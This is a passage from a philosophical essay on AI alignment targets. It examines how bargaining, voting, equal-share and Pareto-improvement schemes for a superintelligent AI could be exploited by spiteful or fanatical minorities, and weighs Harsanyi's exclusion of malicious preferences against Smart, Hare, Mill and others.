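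The fanatics also have to be willing to settle. Suppose the sadist valued every option at exactly the negative of its value to each of the four, so that cake is worth −1 to him, mild spanking 1 and severe spanking 10. The imaginary lottery would then be worth 1.2 to him, so he would turn down the mild spanking. No deal would be possible, and everybody would get cake. The sadist therefore dominates this parliament only if he hates the others enough to frighten them, but not so much that he refuses to compromise.

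The fanatics' influence comes from how important the outcome is to everyone else, so they can have it even if Newberry and Ord are right, as they may well be, that a theory can't gain influence overall just by treating more decisions as important. The same thing could happen with moral theories if, under one theory, the AI should do whatever is worst under another. But as Cederborg notes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), it would be surprising to find such a theory among those that one person takes seriously, while among billions of people some are certain to want to hurt others. Bostrom's trick was reasonable for its original purpose but became dangerous when the delegates began to represent people.

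### Yudkowsky's 1 percent

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital accepting Cederborg's point. He calls agents "spoilants" if they sincerely want the reverse of what others want, or want something that happens to be about as bad for others. He also assumes "negative skew", which means that the same resources can do far more harm than good. In his example, 1 percent of people would prefer to create hell for everybody but themselves. Compared with an empty future, heaven is worth +1 to the others and hell is worth −100.

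If the talks fail, the others expect heaven with a probability of 99 percent and hell with a probability of 1 percent:

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01$$

An empty future is worth 0, which is slightly better. The other 99 percent should therefore agree to let the spoilants use all the resources and leave nothing for anyone else, rather than accept the draw. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build CEV.

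His 1 percent is only just enough. If a fraction $s$ of the population are spoilants and hell is $k$ times as bad as heaven is good, the baseline is $(1-s) - sk$, which is negative when

$$s > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

With $k = 100$ the threshold is about 0.99 percent, and with $k = 10$ it is about 9 percent. The heavily discounted survey results on creating hell suggested that 3 to 6 percent of people might want to. For a minority that size to reach the threshold, $k$ would have to be between about 16 and 32. That is a modest assumption, since many people would refuse a day of the worst torture even if a month of bliss came with it. However, most of those respondents wanted hell only for people they consider evil, so anyone who didn't expect to be counted among the evil, and didn't mind what happened to those who were, would have less to fear from the draw.

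The spoilants also wouldn't necessarily get everything. The others would accept that deal as a last resort, but they would accept any better one too, so the result depends on how the parties divide the gains. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the Nash bargaining solution, the standard rule in economics, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline.

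To apply it here, take 100 people, one of them a spoilant. He values hell for the others at 1, having all the resources to himself at 0.5, and heaven for the others at 0. If he gets a fraction $\lambda$ of everything and the others turn the rest into heaven, the product is

$$\big(0.01(1+k) - \lambda\big)^{99}\,\big(0.5\lambda - 0.01\big)$$

The first bracket is what each of the 99 others gains compared with the draw, and the second is what the spoilant gains. The product is largest at $\lambda = 0.0001(1+k) + 0.0198$, or at 1 if that formula gives more than 1.

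| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | What the single spoilant gets |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% of everything |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's own numbers, the spoilant gets about three times an equal share, which is unfair but far from stealing the entire future. As hell gets worse, that share rises alarmingly quickly, even though the spoilant still represents only 1 percent of the population. Cederborg describes the same pattern with a man named Bill, who thinks every other human deserves to suffer. Bill can ask for only a minor concession if he wants the AI to do everyone a minor harm, but he gets more power the more harm he wants.

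Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also discuss other baselines. The "anti-utopia" point gives each party the worst outcome available to it. The others would then start from certain hell, and the spoilant would get everything even at $k = 100$. Another baseline is doing nothing. If failed talks led to an empty future that gave the spoilant no satisfaction, the same rule would give him exactly 1 percent, however cruel he was. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that for moral theories there is no obvious fact about what would happen without an agreement, so one has to choose a baseline that gives sensible results. The designers of an AI would be in much the same position.

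### Without the lottery

The designers could also tell the delegates the truth, that the option with the most votes wins. Small groups of fanatics would then lose their power, but any majority that always votes together could do what it liked to everyone else. Cederborg imagines 51 percent of people who agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, but an all-powerful AI would remove that risk. The imaginary lottery was meant to make such a majority cautious, but it also gave the fanatics their power.

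Adding up preferences instead of bargaining has a different flaw, which is that one person can outweigh everyone else. One method rescales each person's scores for all the possible outcomes so that they vary equally, which is supposed to give everybody an equal say, and then picks the outcome with the highest total. Cederborg considers somebody who likes exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless. If there are $N$ possible outcomes, his scores hardly vary before rescaling, so rescaling puts his favourite about $\sqrt{N}$ above everything else. For an ordinary person who finds half the outcomes good and half bad, the gap is only 2. Eight billion such people can together outweigh him by at most 16 billion, so he wins if $N$ is larger than about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$. An AI choosing how to arrange the universe has far more options than that. He needn't be hostile to anybody,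 but his favourite outcome would be chosen even if it were terrible for everyone else.

### Equal shares as the baseline

Yudkowsky's numbers are easy to apply to equal shares, although his note doesn't consider them. Suppose each person gets one share behind secure borders if the talks fail. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes a similar idea for moral uncertainty, a kind of internal bargaining in which each moral theory first receives some of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it.

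This is much better for someone who cares only about her own life. If one share is enough to give Ada her heaven, which is worth 1 to her, she has no reason to give the spoilants anything.

Now suppose that Ada cares about suffering wherever it happens, in proportion to how much of it there is. The spoilants control 1 percent of the resources and can fill their shares with minds that they create in order to torment them. Everybody else turns the remaining 99 percent into heaven. The value to Ada is again

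$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

The random draw gave a 1 percent chance that hell would fill the universe, and equal shares make it certain that hell fills 1 percent of it. These are equally bad to someone whose concern is strictly proportional to the amount of hell. The borders protect Ada's body but not the things she cares about. In Cederborg's lesser punishment, the AI likewise never had to touch the heretics, because it created new victims they would care about.

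Equal shares still have some advantages. Under the draw, everyone has to make concessions to the spoilants because everyone might end up in their hell. Under equal shares, only people who care about suffering elsewhere have a reason to give them anything. If ten of the 99 others care, the spoilants can get at most ten extra shares. A fanatic who wants to punish living heretics, and would get no satisfaction from tormenting newly created ones, has nothing to bargain with under equal shares. If the rules forbid anyone to create minds that suffer, the calculation changes because there is no hell to subtract.

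A settlement may also require little from the others. In the bargaining example, the spoilant gets 0.01 from running a hell in his own share and would get the same from enjoying two shares peacefully, so anything over one extra share is enough to make him stop. If the 99 others gave up slightly more than one share between them, their value would rise from −0.01 to nearly 0.98. But he can hold out for more, and the bargaining problems between shareholders apply here as well.

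In one respect, equal shares do worse than the parliament. There, the four couldn't make a deal with the sadist, because he valued everything at exactly the opposite of what it was worth to them, so they outvoted him and got their cake. A spoilant like that can't make a deal under equal shares either, but nobody can outvote him inside his own share, so he creates his hell there.

### Allowing only improvements for everyone

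The AI researcher known as davidad proposed another repair, in which the imaginary dictator may choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. That world becomes a second baseline, which limits the available options, while the random draw still determines how strong a position each delegate bargains from. Hurting heretics is ruled out because they would be better off without the AI.

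If a world without superintelligence counts as 0, this seems to solve Yudkowsky's problem. A spoilant picked by the draw could do no worse than leave the others at 0. Their baseline is then at least $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$, so he has hardly anything to threaten them with.

Cederborg's 2025 essay argues that the rule leaves the AI with no permitted action. Bob thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics, and that it would be terrible for an unethical AI to determine the fate of the world. He would therefore rather have no AI than one that leaves a heretic called Dave unpunished. Dave would rather have no AI than one that punishes him. Any AI that acts will either punish Dave, which makes Dave worse off than he would be without it, or leave him unpunished, which does the same to Bob. This is true whatever the other eight billion people want. Even if the AI does nothing, Bob is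 unhappy, because an unethical AI now exists.

The critic who had argued with Cederborg about cakes resisted this for some time. He or she suggested that the delegates could vote to build a new AI that is unable to punish anybody, and so has no duty to, or else many AIs of only human ability, none of which determines the fate of the world. Cederborg answered that Bob would blame the AI that built them, because creating a successor that can't punish Dave is another way of leaving him unpunished, and filling the world with new AIs also determines its fate.

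Under davidad's rule, the delegates receive a finished list of permitted actions, and nobody is responsible for making sure the list isn't empty. The delegates therefore can't add an ingenious way out, which the critic also expected them to find because they knew everything and had reflected for an eternity. If they could add actions, the fanatics' delegates could too, and might find a way to restore the punishments.

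Bob might also change his mind after extrapolation, but the rule fails unless everyone like him does, which is unlikely among billions of people. Suppose only one person in a billion would still hold such a view after reflection. Among eight billion people, you would expect eight who do, and the chance of there being none is about 0.03 percent.

The critic eventually accepted the argument for davidad's baseline but proposed another, in which the AI already exists and an action is compared with the AI doing nothing, to see whether it is better for everybody. If building the AI was a moral error, it is too late to undo it, and Bob can no longer object to an option merely because an unpunishing AI exists. He also has to consider that somebody will probably build another AI if this one does nothing.

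Cederborg replied by introducing Bob2, who agrees with Bob about everything except whether an AI that never acts counts as anyone. Bob2 thinks it doesn't, any more than a rock does, so he considers an inactive AI neither unethical nor in charge of anything. Once the AI acts without punishing Dave, Bob2 considers it both unethical and in charge, so he thinks any action that spares Dave is worse than inaction. The critic found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, and it does seem easier to imagine people who hold Bob's view. But Bob2's view isn't incoherent, and a rule that requires unanimous approval doesn't exclude people for having unusual views.

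A different reply was that, with septillions of stars within reach, there should be many ways to benefit everybody, provided that people's demands aren't pathological. Cederborg answered that the number of options makes no difference if one person insists on something and another refuses it, because every option either includes that thing or doesn't.

Cederborg's most extreme case involves two people, Gregg and Jeff. Both want heretics to suffer, but they belong to incompatible religions, and everyone who could exist is a heretic according to at least one of them. Making anybody's life better therefore makes things worse for Gregg or for Jeff. This is true even if the baseline is that the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can, so no one's pain could be relieved. Cederborg grants that such people must be very rare, since they have to be too rigid for any bribe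 to work, but two are enough to block every improvement. The critic reasonably regarded them as an example of pathological demands.

Ignoring objections that come from hostility would not solve this problem, as Cederborg shows with an example of two men who wish nobody any harm. Long ago, somebody destroyed an Egyptian temple of the Middle Kingdom and used its stones for a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed as well. Intef believes that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple has a duty to do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. If each would rather have no AI than one that fails in this duty, the AI again has no permitted action, even though most people would be happy with either temple. The example requires both men to care more about these stones than about everything an AI could do for the world, even after extrapolation. But it does show that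 the rule's weakness comes from giving everyone a veto, which people might use for reasons other than hostility.

Loosening the rule until it permits something is risky too. Suppose only two people count. Bob considers half of humanity heretics and might accept a deal, but only if the heretics suffer. The other person is an altruist who will accept a deal only if people's lives improve on average. If everyone's quality of life starts at 0, both could accept a world in which the heretics are at −10 and everyone else is at +12, since the average is +1. Cederborg thinks that people like Bob, who are almost impossible to satisfy, would dominate any such compromise, just as they dominated the original parliament.

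Equal-share schemes also fail davidad's test, because Bob would rather have no AI than one that gives Dave a share and leaves him in peace. Economists often talk about Pareto improvements but rarely run into this problem. Cederborg imagines an economist named Erik who claims that his reform makes everybody better off. If someone objected that the reform helps heretics, and so disappoints people who want heretics to burn in hell, Erik would presumably reply that satisfying such people isn't the purpose of economic policy. He can dismiss them because they have no veto over economic policy, but davidad's rule would give each of them a veto over the AI.

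## Should malicious preferences be left out of the count?

Erik, the economist in Cederborg's example, ignores people who want heretics to burn, but he offers no principle for doing so. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply one in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). As a utilitarian, he thought the best society is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, with everybody counting equally, but he gave no weight to sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

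### What Harsanyi counted

Harsanyi defined social utility as the average of everyone's utilities. When the number of people is fixed, totals rank the options in the same order, so we can use totals here. A person's utility measures how well the world satisfies her own preferences, because Harsanyi saw no other test of what is good or bad for her. But he used what he called her true preferences, which closely resemble her extrapolated volition and leave out any grudge based on a mistake.

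Harsanyi accepted that some malice might survive this correction, so he excluded it separately. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill. However much goodwill Ada feels towards Ben, it can't oblige her to help him hurt Carl out of spite. Harsanyi concluded that Ben still belongs to the moral community, but without the hostile part of his personality, so his spiteful preferences shouldn't count.

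Suppose that 1,000 onlookers would each gain 1 from watching someone torture a man, who would lose 500. Counting everything, the total is

$$1000 \times 1 - 500 = +500$$

so the torture is an improvement. If the onlookers enjoy it out of sadism, Harsanyi counts their gains as zero, and the total is −500. Merely giving cruel pleasures a low weight would not protect the man for long. At a hundredth of their normal weight, the torture would need more than 50,000 onlookers instead of more than 500, and a broadcast could easily reach that many. The size of the crowd stops mattering only if the weight is zero.

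The way Harsanyi measured utility makes the exclusion more important. He judged how much people want something partly by the risks they would take for it. His example is someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has kept him out of university. Education evidently matters a great deal to this person, and Harsanyi thought society should give it high priority. But a fanatic might accept an even chance of dying in return for an even chance of seeing a heretic punished. The punishment would then be worth at least as much to him as his life, and without the exclusion it would deserve as high a priority as the refugee's education.

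### Does the exclusion follow from his utilitarianism?

Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding up or averaging utilities, and neither one leads to the exclusion. In the first, someone judges a society by imagining that she has an equal chance of occupying every position in it. In the torture example there are 1,001 positions, and her expected utility is

$$\frac{1000 \times 1 - 500}{1001} \approx 0.5$$

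She should therefore choose the torture. She could avoid this result by imagining herself as an onlooker without his cruelty. But Harsanyi tells people comparing utilities to imagine having the other person's tastes, values and psychological make-up, which for an onlooker include the cruelty.

Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem. It assumes that each person's preferences are consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires, and that the moral preferences of the person judging are consistent in the same way. It also assumes a Pareto condition, which is that every Pareto improvement is morally better. From these assumptions Harsanyi proved that the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

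$$W = \sum_j c_j\, U_j, \qquad c_j > 0$$

and treating everyone alike makes the weights equal.

Excluding malicious preferences conflicts with the Pareto condition. Take the two spiteful people from the discussion of trade, each of whom values their own gain minus $b$ times the other's. If $b$ is 2 and both lose 1, each one's utility changes by $-1 + 2 = +1$. Both prefer this outcome, so if nobody else minds, the Pareto condition implies that it is morally better. But Harsanyi removes the spite and counts only the two losses, which total −2, so the outcome is worse. He therefore has to reject the Pareto condition in this case, although he described it as "hardly objectionable".

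Harsanyi could repair the argument by applying the theorem only to the preferences that remain once malice is removed. If these are consistent, the proof still works and again yields a sum. He already needs a similar step, because he replaces people's actual preferences with their true ones before adding them. But Ada would presumably endorse her own true preferences, while a malicious person may go on endorsing her malice however long she reflects. The people who unanimously agree after the repair are therefore partly imaginary. Sen's solution to his paradox also disregards some preferences, but only those that the people who hold them don't want society to act on.

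*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for the summing part of utilitarianism, which Mill, Sidgwick and Hare had taken for granted. His theorem was never meant to show which preferences belong in the sum, and his answer to that question rests on the appeal to goodwill.

That appeal is persuasive in ordinary cases. A father who loves his cruel son has no duty to hand him the cat. But this may be because the father has a small reason to please his son and a much larger reason to protect the cat. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case where the cruel pleasures add up to more than the suffering, like the one with 1,000 onlookers. Many people will feel that a larger crowd does nothing to justify the torture, which supports Harsanyi. But this is a separate moral judgement, and other utilitarians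 who start from goodwill don't share it.

### Counting the sadist's pleasure

J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He also bases it on goodwill, which he calls generalised benevolence. But he concludes that no pleasure is bad in itself, and Harsanyi cites him as an opponent on this point.

Smart imagines a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that others are in terrible pain and is delighted. He compares it with an empty universe and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves. Smart prefers the universe with the deluded sadist, who is happy and has nobody to harm. He thinks that our disgust at the sadist comes from experience, because sadists in the real world nearly always do harm. Similarly, we would find cheese disgusting if someone had given us an electric shock every time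 we tasted it.

This is a fairly good argument that a sadist's pleasure doesn't make things worse by itself. However, the 1,000 onlookers are watching a real victim, and Smart needs some further harm to outweigh their pleasure. He thought there would always be enough in practice. The onlookers might become crueller, for instance, and other people might fear being next. The crowd could probably have enjoyed a chariot race just as much, in which case the torture gave them no more pleasure than the race would have.

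These replies are weaker if a very capable AI organises the torture. It might guarantee that nobody else would ever be a victim and show the event to eight billion people. If each of them gained only one ten-millionth of a unit, their total gain would be 800 units, more than the victim's loss of 500. Smart accepted that technology could turn a disagreement about ultimate values into a practical one. His example is a future in which people spend their evenings stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains with electrodes. A utilitarian who cared only about pleasure would have to approve, while one who also valued knowledge might not.

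The philosopher R. M. Hare also counted every preference, whatever it was for. He distinguished everyday moral thinking, in which people should follow firm principles such as a ban on cruelty, from critical thinking, in which they weigh everyone's preferences to choose those principles. He thought people shouldn't weigh a sadist's pleasure in everyday life, because they make mistakes and favour themselves, so a firm ban works better. Harsanyi returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). The paper appeared in *Hare and Critics* (Seanor and Fotion, 1988), a collection that includes Hare's point-by-point replies.

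Hare's approach protects the victim partly because people are bad at critical thinking. An AI that knew everyone's preferences might be very good at it, and so would have less reason to rely on everyday principles. It could just add 1,000 and subtract 500. A defender of Hare could answer that we should still build the AI to follow the ban, since we might make a mistake in building it.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng takes a position between Harsanyi and Smart. Ng would count the happiness a person actually feels, but ignore any concern for other people's welfare, kind or malicious, that doesn't affect her own happiness. Someone who merely prefers that the man suffer then adds nothing to the total, but an onlooker who enjoys the spectacle still adds 1, so Ng's proposal doesn't help the man if the crowd enjoys watching.

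In *Upton on Evil Pleasures*, Scarre (2009) tries to protect the victim of sadism without abandoning utilitarianism. He distinguishes happiness from pleasure and argues that sadists insult their own human qualities by enjoying the suffering of people who share them. They then can't respect themselves, so their pleasure doesn't offset the victim's suffering. Hugh Upton objected that Scarre was merely stipulating this. The objection has some force, because malignant narcissists seem to be at ease with their cruelty. Scarre can maintain that they lack self-respect only if it is something people can lose without noticing.

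Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (2010, first printed in 1986) starts from the idea that some preferences are too perverse to deserve respect. If we judge acts only by how much satisfaction people get, we can't distinguish feeding a starving man from indulging his sadism when both satisfy him equally. "Laundering" means cleaning up preferences before adding them up. Smart would reply that the difference lies in what happens to the victim, which we have already counted.

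Laundering changes the sum, whereas giving the victim a right forbids certain results whatever the sum is. Harsanyi wanted both. He thought society does better if people respect a network of rights even when breaking one would be slightly more useful, and such a network would presumably protect the man from the onlookers without laundering. But laundering also applies where nobody's rights are at stake. Suppose a town must choose between two equally good sites for a bus depot, and one resident wants it next to the house of somebody he hates. Harsanyi would not let the resident's hatred break the tie.

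This is awkward for welfarism, the view that how good a world is depends only on how well individuals fare in it. Bramble lists malicious pleasure among the most serious objections to welfarism. Anyone who says that a sadist fares better when he gets his way, but that this does nothing to improve the world, has given up welfarism. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita goes further and argues that Harsanyi's reliance on preferences leads to a defective morality. De Vita wants to compare people's wellbeing by a standard that doesn't depend on their own preferences. Such a standard could easily rule out sadism, but people would have to agree on it, and the point of equal shares was to avoid needing such agreement.

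### Envy or fairness, cruelty or justice?

Someone who accepts Harsanyi's exclusion still has to decide which preferences are malicious. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, which means punishing someone for violating a social norm. Either kind of motive can lead Ada to pay to make Ben worse off, so we can't infer her motive from the payment alone. The players who destroyed each other's winnings in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment might have been envious, or they might have thought the arbitrary bonuses were unfair.

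Asking what someone would want in different circumstances can help distinguish envy from a concern for equality. Suppose Ben has 12, Ada has 8, and she wants somebody to take 4 from him. If she cares about equality, she should be satisfied once they both have 8, and she should accept the same treatment if she were the one with 12. If she is envious, she may want more taken from him until she is ahead, and she would defend her own lead. An AI that could work out her extrapolated volition could probably answer these hypothetical questions even if she wanted to hide the answers.

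But people often have both motives. Ada may sincerely believe in equality but have come to that belief because she envied Ben. To remove only the envy, the AI would have to work out what she would want if she had never been envious, and there may be no single answer.

A similar test applies to cruelty. If a man being punished turned out to be innocent, a sadist would still enjoy his pain, while someone who wanted justice would be appalled. Cederborg's Bob is more like the person who wants justice, because he would happily leave Dave alone if Dave weren't a heretic. Bob wishes nobody harm for its own sake, so it isn't clear that he is sadistic or malicious. People like Bob may well be more common than sadists, since the wish to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism in the survey.

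In the torture example, suppose that 600 of the 1,000 onlookers think the man deserves it and the other 400 are simply cruel. Excluding the cruel ones leaves

$$600 - 500 = +100$$

so the torture goes ahead. Harsanyi might reply that the 600 are really resentful, and he does exclude resentment. But then he risks excluding too much. If a swindler takes a woman's savings, she may resent him and want a court to sell his house to repay her. Most people would consider that a just demand.

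Harsanyi could still count her interest in getting the money back and exclude only her satisfaction at the swindler's ruin. That seems sensible, but he lists antisocial preferences without giving a test for recognising them. In a footnote, he mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that we must respect only people's legitimate interests. The exclusion would be a special case of Nelson's principle. Harsanyi regretted that Nelson had no clear criterion for legitimate interests, but left the problem for another occasion himself.

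### Dropping preferences that invert someone's utility

One way to avoid judging motives is to look at what a preference is about. The critic who argued with Cederborg under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* suggested dropping only the preferences that invert another person's utility. This would still count people's wish for Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but not a wish for him to suffer.

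In the notation from the beginning, this means setting every negative $a_{ij}$ to zero and leaving $w_{ij}$ unchanged. This removes any benefit Ben gets from Dave enjoying his life less, but keeps any dislike Ben has of the noise of the knuckles.

The critic suggested two places to apply the rule. It could change what the delegates want, so that nobody bargains for Dave's misery. Or it could apply when the AI decides which options are Pareto improvements, so that nobody can block an option because it makes Dave happier. The critic also expected an objection about Gregg, who likes watching heretics burn because he finds it beautiful. The AI could show Gregg convincing images of burning heretics, which will satisfy him if his preference is really aesthetic.

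Cederborg agreed that preferences about one's own experiences cause no problem, but his fanatics have preferences about what really happens. He describes George, who wants every heretic to undergo a specific treatment. George needn't hate anybody or feel strongly about it, and may only think the universe would be sort of nice that way. If the treatment is a hundred lashes, George would want Dave to have them even if Dave came to enjoy them. George's preference therefore belongs in $w$, and the critic's rule doesn't exclude it.

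George doesn't have to choose the treatment himself. He could ask the AI to put heretics in whatever situation George would regret most, which the AI can work out without considering how any heretic feels. Bob's preference would still be counted too, because he objects to an AI that fails in its duty, whatever he thinks about Dave's happiness.

Excluding all preferences about how other people live would deal with George, but it would also exclude the preferences of people who interfere out of care or faith. Under a rule that requires unanimous approval, even this might not be enough. In an example even more contrived than the original, Cederborg imagines an AI that ignores every preference that refers to the AI itself or to any human, and every preference that is dangerous, hateful or hard to satisfy. Intef and Ahmose, who want the same stones for different temples, can still block everything.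 This is because a later AI will destroy the stones by accident if the first does nothing, and each man prefers that to someone deliberately building the wrong temple.

Cederborg thinks each person should have a meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. The AI then couldn't act on Bob's wish to punish Dave without giving Dave a say. Nobody would have to decide whether Bob is cruel or devout, or change his values to make him harmless. Cederborg considers this influence necessary for basic safety, but far from sufficient. The proposal is easiest to apply to preferences about a single person. If Ada wants nobody to gamble, her preference concerns every gambler, and the proposal doesn't specify how much say each of them should have.

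### What changes in a bargain and what stays the same in a share

An exclusion can work very well when delegates bargain over everything at once, because they ask only for what their instructions tell them to want. In the earlier bargain between 99 ordinary people and one spoilant, the spoilant valued hell for the others at 1 and all the resources for himself at 0.5. If the designers removed his wish for hell and the imaginary lottery picked him, he would take all the resources and leave the others with nothing, which is worth 0 to them. Without a deal, the others can therefore expect 0.99 and he can expect 0.005.

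If he gets a fraction $\lambda$ of everything, the others gain $0.01 - \lambda$ compared with the lottery, and he gains $0.5\,(\lambda - 0.01)$. Both sides avoid a loss only at $\lambda = 0.01$, so he gets exactly an equal share, however terrible hell would have been.

| How many times as bad hell is as heaven is good | Spoilant's part if his wish for hell counts | Spoilant's part if it doesn't |
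|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

This assumes that the critic's rule excludes his preference. If he wants the others to undergo a specific treatment, as George does, and they find it just as bad as hell, the rule changes nothing and the middle column still applies.

Malice is harder to exclude when real people have to consent to a deal. In the cake example, the fanatic valued his own cake minus the nine heretics' cake. If we count only his own cake, the natural way to divide twenty new cakes among ten people is two each. But by his actual preferences he gains 2 and loses 18, so he is 16 worse off and will refuse. An AI that hands out the cakes can ignore his refusal, but heretics who need his agreement can't. Excluding his malice therefore requires someone with the power to take away his veto.

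An equal-share scheme can leave out malicious preferences mostly through its common rules. Its designers could ignore malice when they set the borders or decide who deserves compensation. They could also forbid malicious uses of Roko's veto. That would stop ten people from burning their spare resources to ruin nine others out of hatred, but not out of sincere disapproval of how those nine lived.

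Leaving Ben's malice out of the count wouldn't stop him from acting on it within his own share, because an equal-share scheme lets him use that share as he wishes, whether or not this increases the total. If he hates Ada, he can cover his planets with statues that mock her and refuse every trade that would benefit her. Suppose the statues are worth 5 to him and Ada, who knows about them, loses 1. They add 4 to the total if every preference counts, but subtract 1 if Ben's malice is excluded. A planner who followed Harsanyi's sum would then want to remove the statues, while an equal-share scheme would leave them standing.

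The designers could instead build the exclusion into each shareholder's AI. Ben's AI would then serve all his wishes except the hostile ones, so it would refuse to build the statues. Since Ben could do very little with a galaxy without his AI, this would amount to a ban. The ban would also depend entirely on the shareholder's motive. Ben's AI would refuse to create minds for him to torment out of cruelty, but another shareholder's AI might create the same minds, suffering just as much, if its owner were merely curious.

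## What about people who interfere out of care or faith?

Excluding malice doesn't rule out interference motivated by care or faith. Ada may want Ben's casinos closed because she fears they will ruin him, or because she believes God forbids gambling. She doesn't wish him harm in either case, so both wishes still count under Harsanyi's original exclusion. Anyone who wants to protect Ben from these wishes needs a different argument.

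### The case for stepping in

A paternalist can begin with people who already want someone to stop them. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes Jack, a heavy smoker who has decided after much thought that he should quit but can seldom resist lighting up. Anyone who hid his cigarettes would be helping him do what he prefers. Harsanyi also refuses to count compulsions as real preferences, and he thinks that the more pointless someone's behaviour seems, the more likely a psychological disturbance is causing it. He says this about a man, imagined by the philosopher John Rawls, who spends all his time counting blades of grass. If Ben filled a galaxy with slot machines and played them for a billion years, Ada could reasonably suspect that he too was disturbed.

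People can also ruin themselves more thoroughly in their own share than on Earth. A man who gambles away his wages eventually runs out of money and has friends who can talk to him, but a shareholder with an obedient AI may never run out and may have no friends within a million light years. He could even alter his own mind to want nothing but slot machines. His AI might then work out his extrapolated volition carefully, but it would start from the person he had turned himself into and might well find him content. If Ada tries to stop Ben before he does this, she is defending what he wants now against what he is about to become.

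A believer who wants her neighbours saved has the same kind of concern, with far more at stake. Suppose that interfering with Ben costs him $c$, that it has a probability $p$ of saving him, and that salvation is worth $S$ to him. She should interfere whenever

$$pS > c$$

If $S$ is infinite, this holds for any finite cost and any probability above zero. She thinks people who leave Ben alone out of respect for his choices are failing to protect him from a disaster he can't see coming.

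Other believers want God obeyed, whether or not obedience is good for Ben. They can object to the division itself, because if God made the galaxies, then the galaxies belong to God, and the planners have given away something that was never theirs. These believers see every share as being like a rented house. If Ben used a rented house in a way the owner had forbidden, a friend of the owner who complained would not be nosy, because Ben would be misusing someone else's property.

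That argument is hard to answer. A planner can reply that somebody has to divide the galaxies somehow, but dividing them equally still takes a position on religion, because it makes sense only if nobody already owns them.

### Mill, and people who disagree in good faith

Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) quotes John Stuart Mill's classic reply to paternalists in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may force a person to do something, or to refrain from it, only to prevent harm to others. In his view, people who think that complying would make him happier, or would be wise or right, may argue with him but may not force him.

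Mill's practical objection to interference was that outsiders usually get it wrong, because each person cares most about his own life and knows it best. Harsanyi gives the example of Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last and very painful illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A doctor who secretly gave him morphine out of kindness would have taken away the clarity he most wanted to keep.

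An AI may know Ben better than he knows himself. That seems to weaken Mill's argument, but it is a reason to rely on Ben's AI, not on Ada, who has no special knowledge to add. If the casinos are bad for Ben by his own standards, his AI can close them. If they are good for him by those standards, Ada has to argue that his standards are wrong. Harsanyi doubted that anyone could show this. He imagined Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian, and who chooses history. Somebody might show that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But if the complaint is that mathematics is simply more valuable, and Peter doesn't care about that kind of value, Harsanyi couldn't see how any rational argument would show that Peter ought to care. A believer would say that God's commands supply the argument, though it can only persuade people who accept that God gave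 them.

Mill's principle still allows some of what paternalists want. He thought nobody may sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Somebody who rewires his own mind to want only slot machines does something similar. A follower of Mill could therefore accept a long waiting period before irreversible changes of that kind, or even a ban on them. This would deal with the paternalist's most worrying case without giving Ada any control over what Ben builds.

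Ada may also decline to help. Harsanyi distinguishes positive paternalism, which uses force, from negative paternalism, which only withholds assistance. He thinks he has no duty to buy an alcoholic another drink, and no right to forcibly stop the alcoholic from drinking. He would allow force only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the drinker or serious damage to innocent bystanders. Under equal shares, Ada could refuse to sell Ben materials for casinos, but she would have to let him build casinos out of his own planets.

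Mill compared people who are offended by someone's opinions to a thief who wants a purse, whose wish counts for less than the owner's wish to keep it. This comparison is a weaker reply to a believer who thinks that Ben's share belongs to God, because she denies that Ben is the owner.

One reply, based on reasonable disagreement, works without settling who owns the galaxies. Rawls argued that honest and intelligent people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, because the evidence is difficult and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. Followers of each faith would apply a rule such as "the true faith governs every share" in their own favour. Ada would impose austerity on Ben, while an equally sincere neighbour of another faith would impose on Ada what she considers idolatry. Both believe the stakes are infinite, so by the inequality above both should go ahead.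 Ada can say that the two cases differ because she is right, but her neighbour can say the same.

Extrapolation strengthens this reply. If Ben would share Ada's faith after extrapolation, his own AI will act on it without any pressure from her. If he would not, Ada is trying to overrule someone who has the same information she has and has considered every argument she could make. She might answer, as many believers do, that faith is a gift from God that no argument produces, but then it's hard to see how force would produce it either.

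The philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that force can bring people to church but can't make them believe what they hear there. This is less certain if an AI can alter minds, though a believer would then have to ask whether God wants belief produced that way. Locke's argument also won't deter someone who wants only outward obedience, such as rest on the Sabbath.

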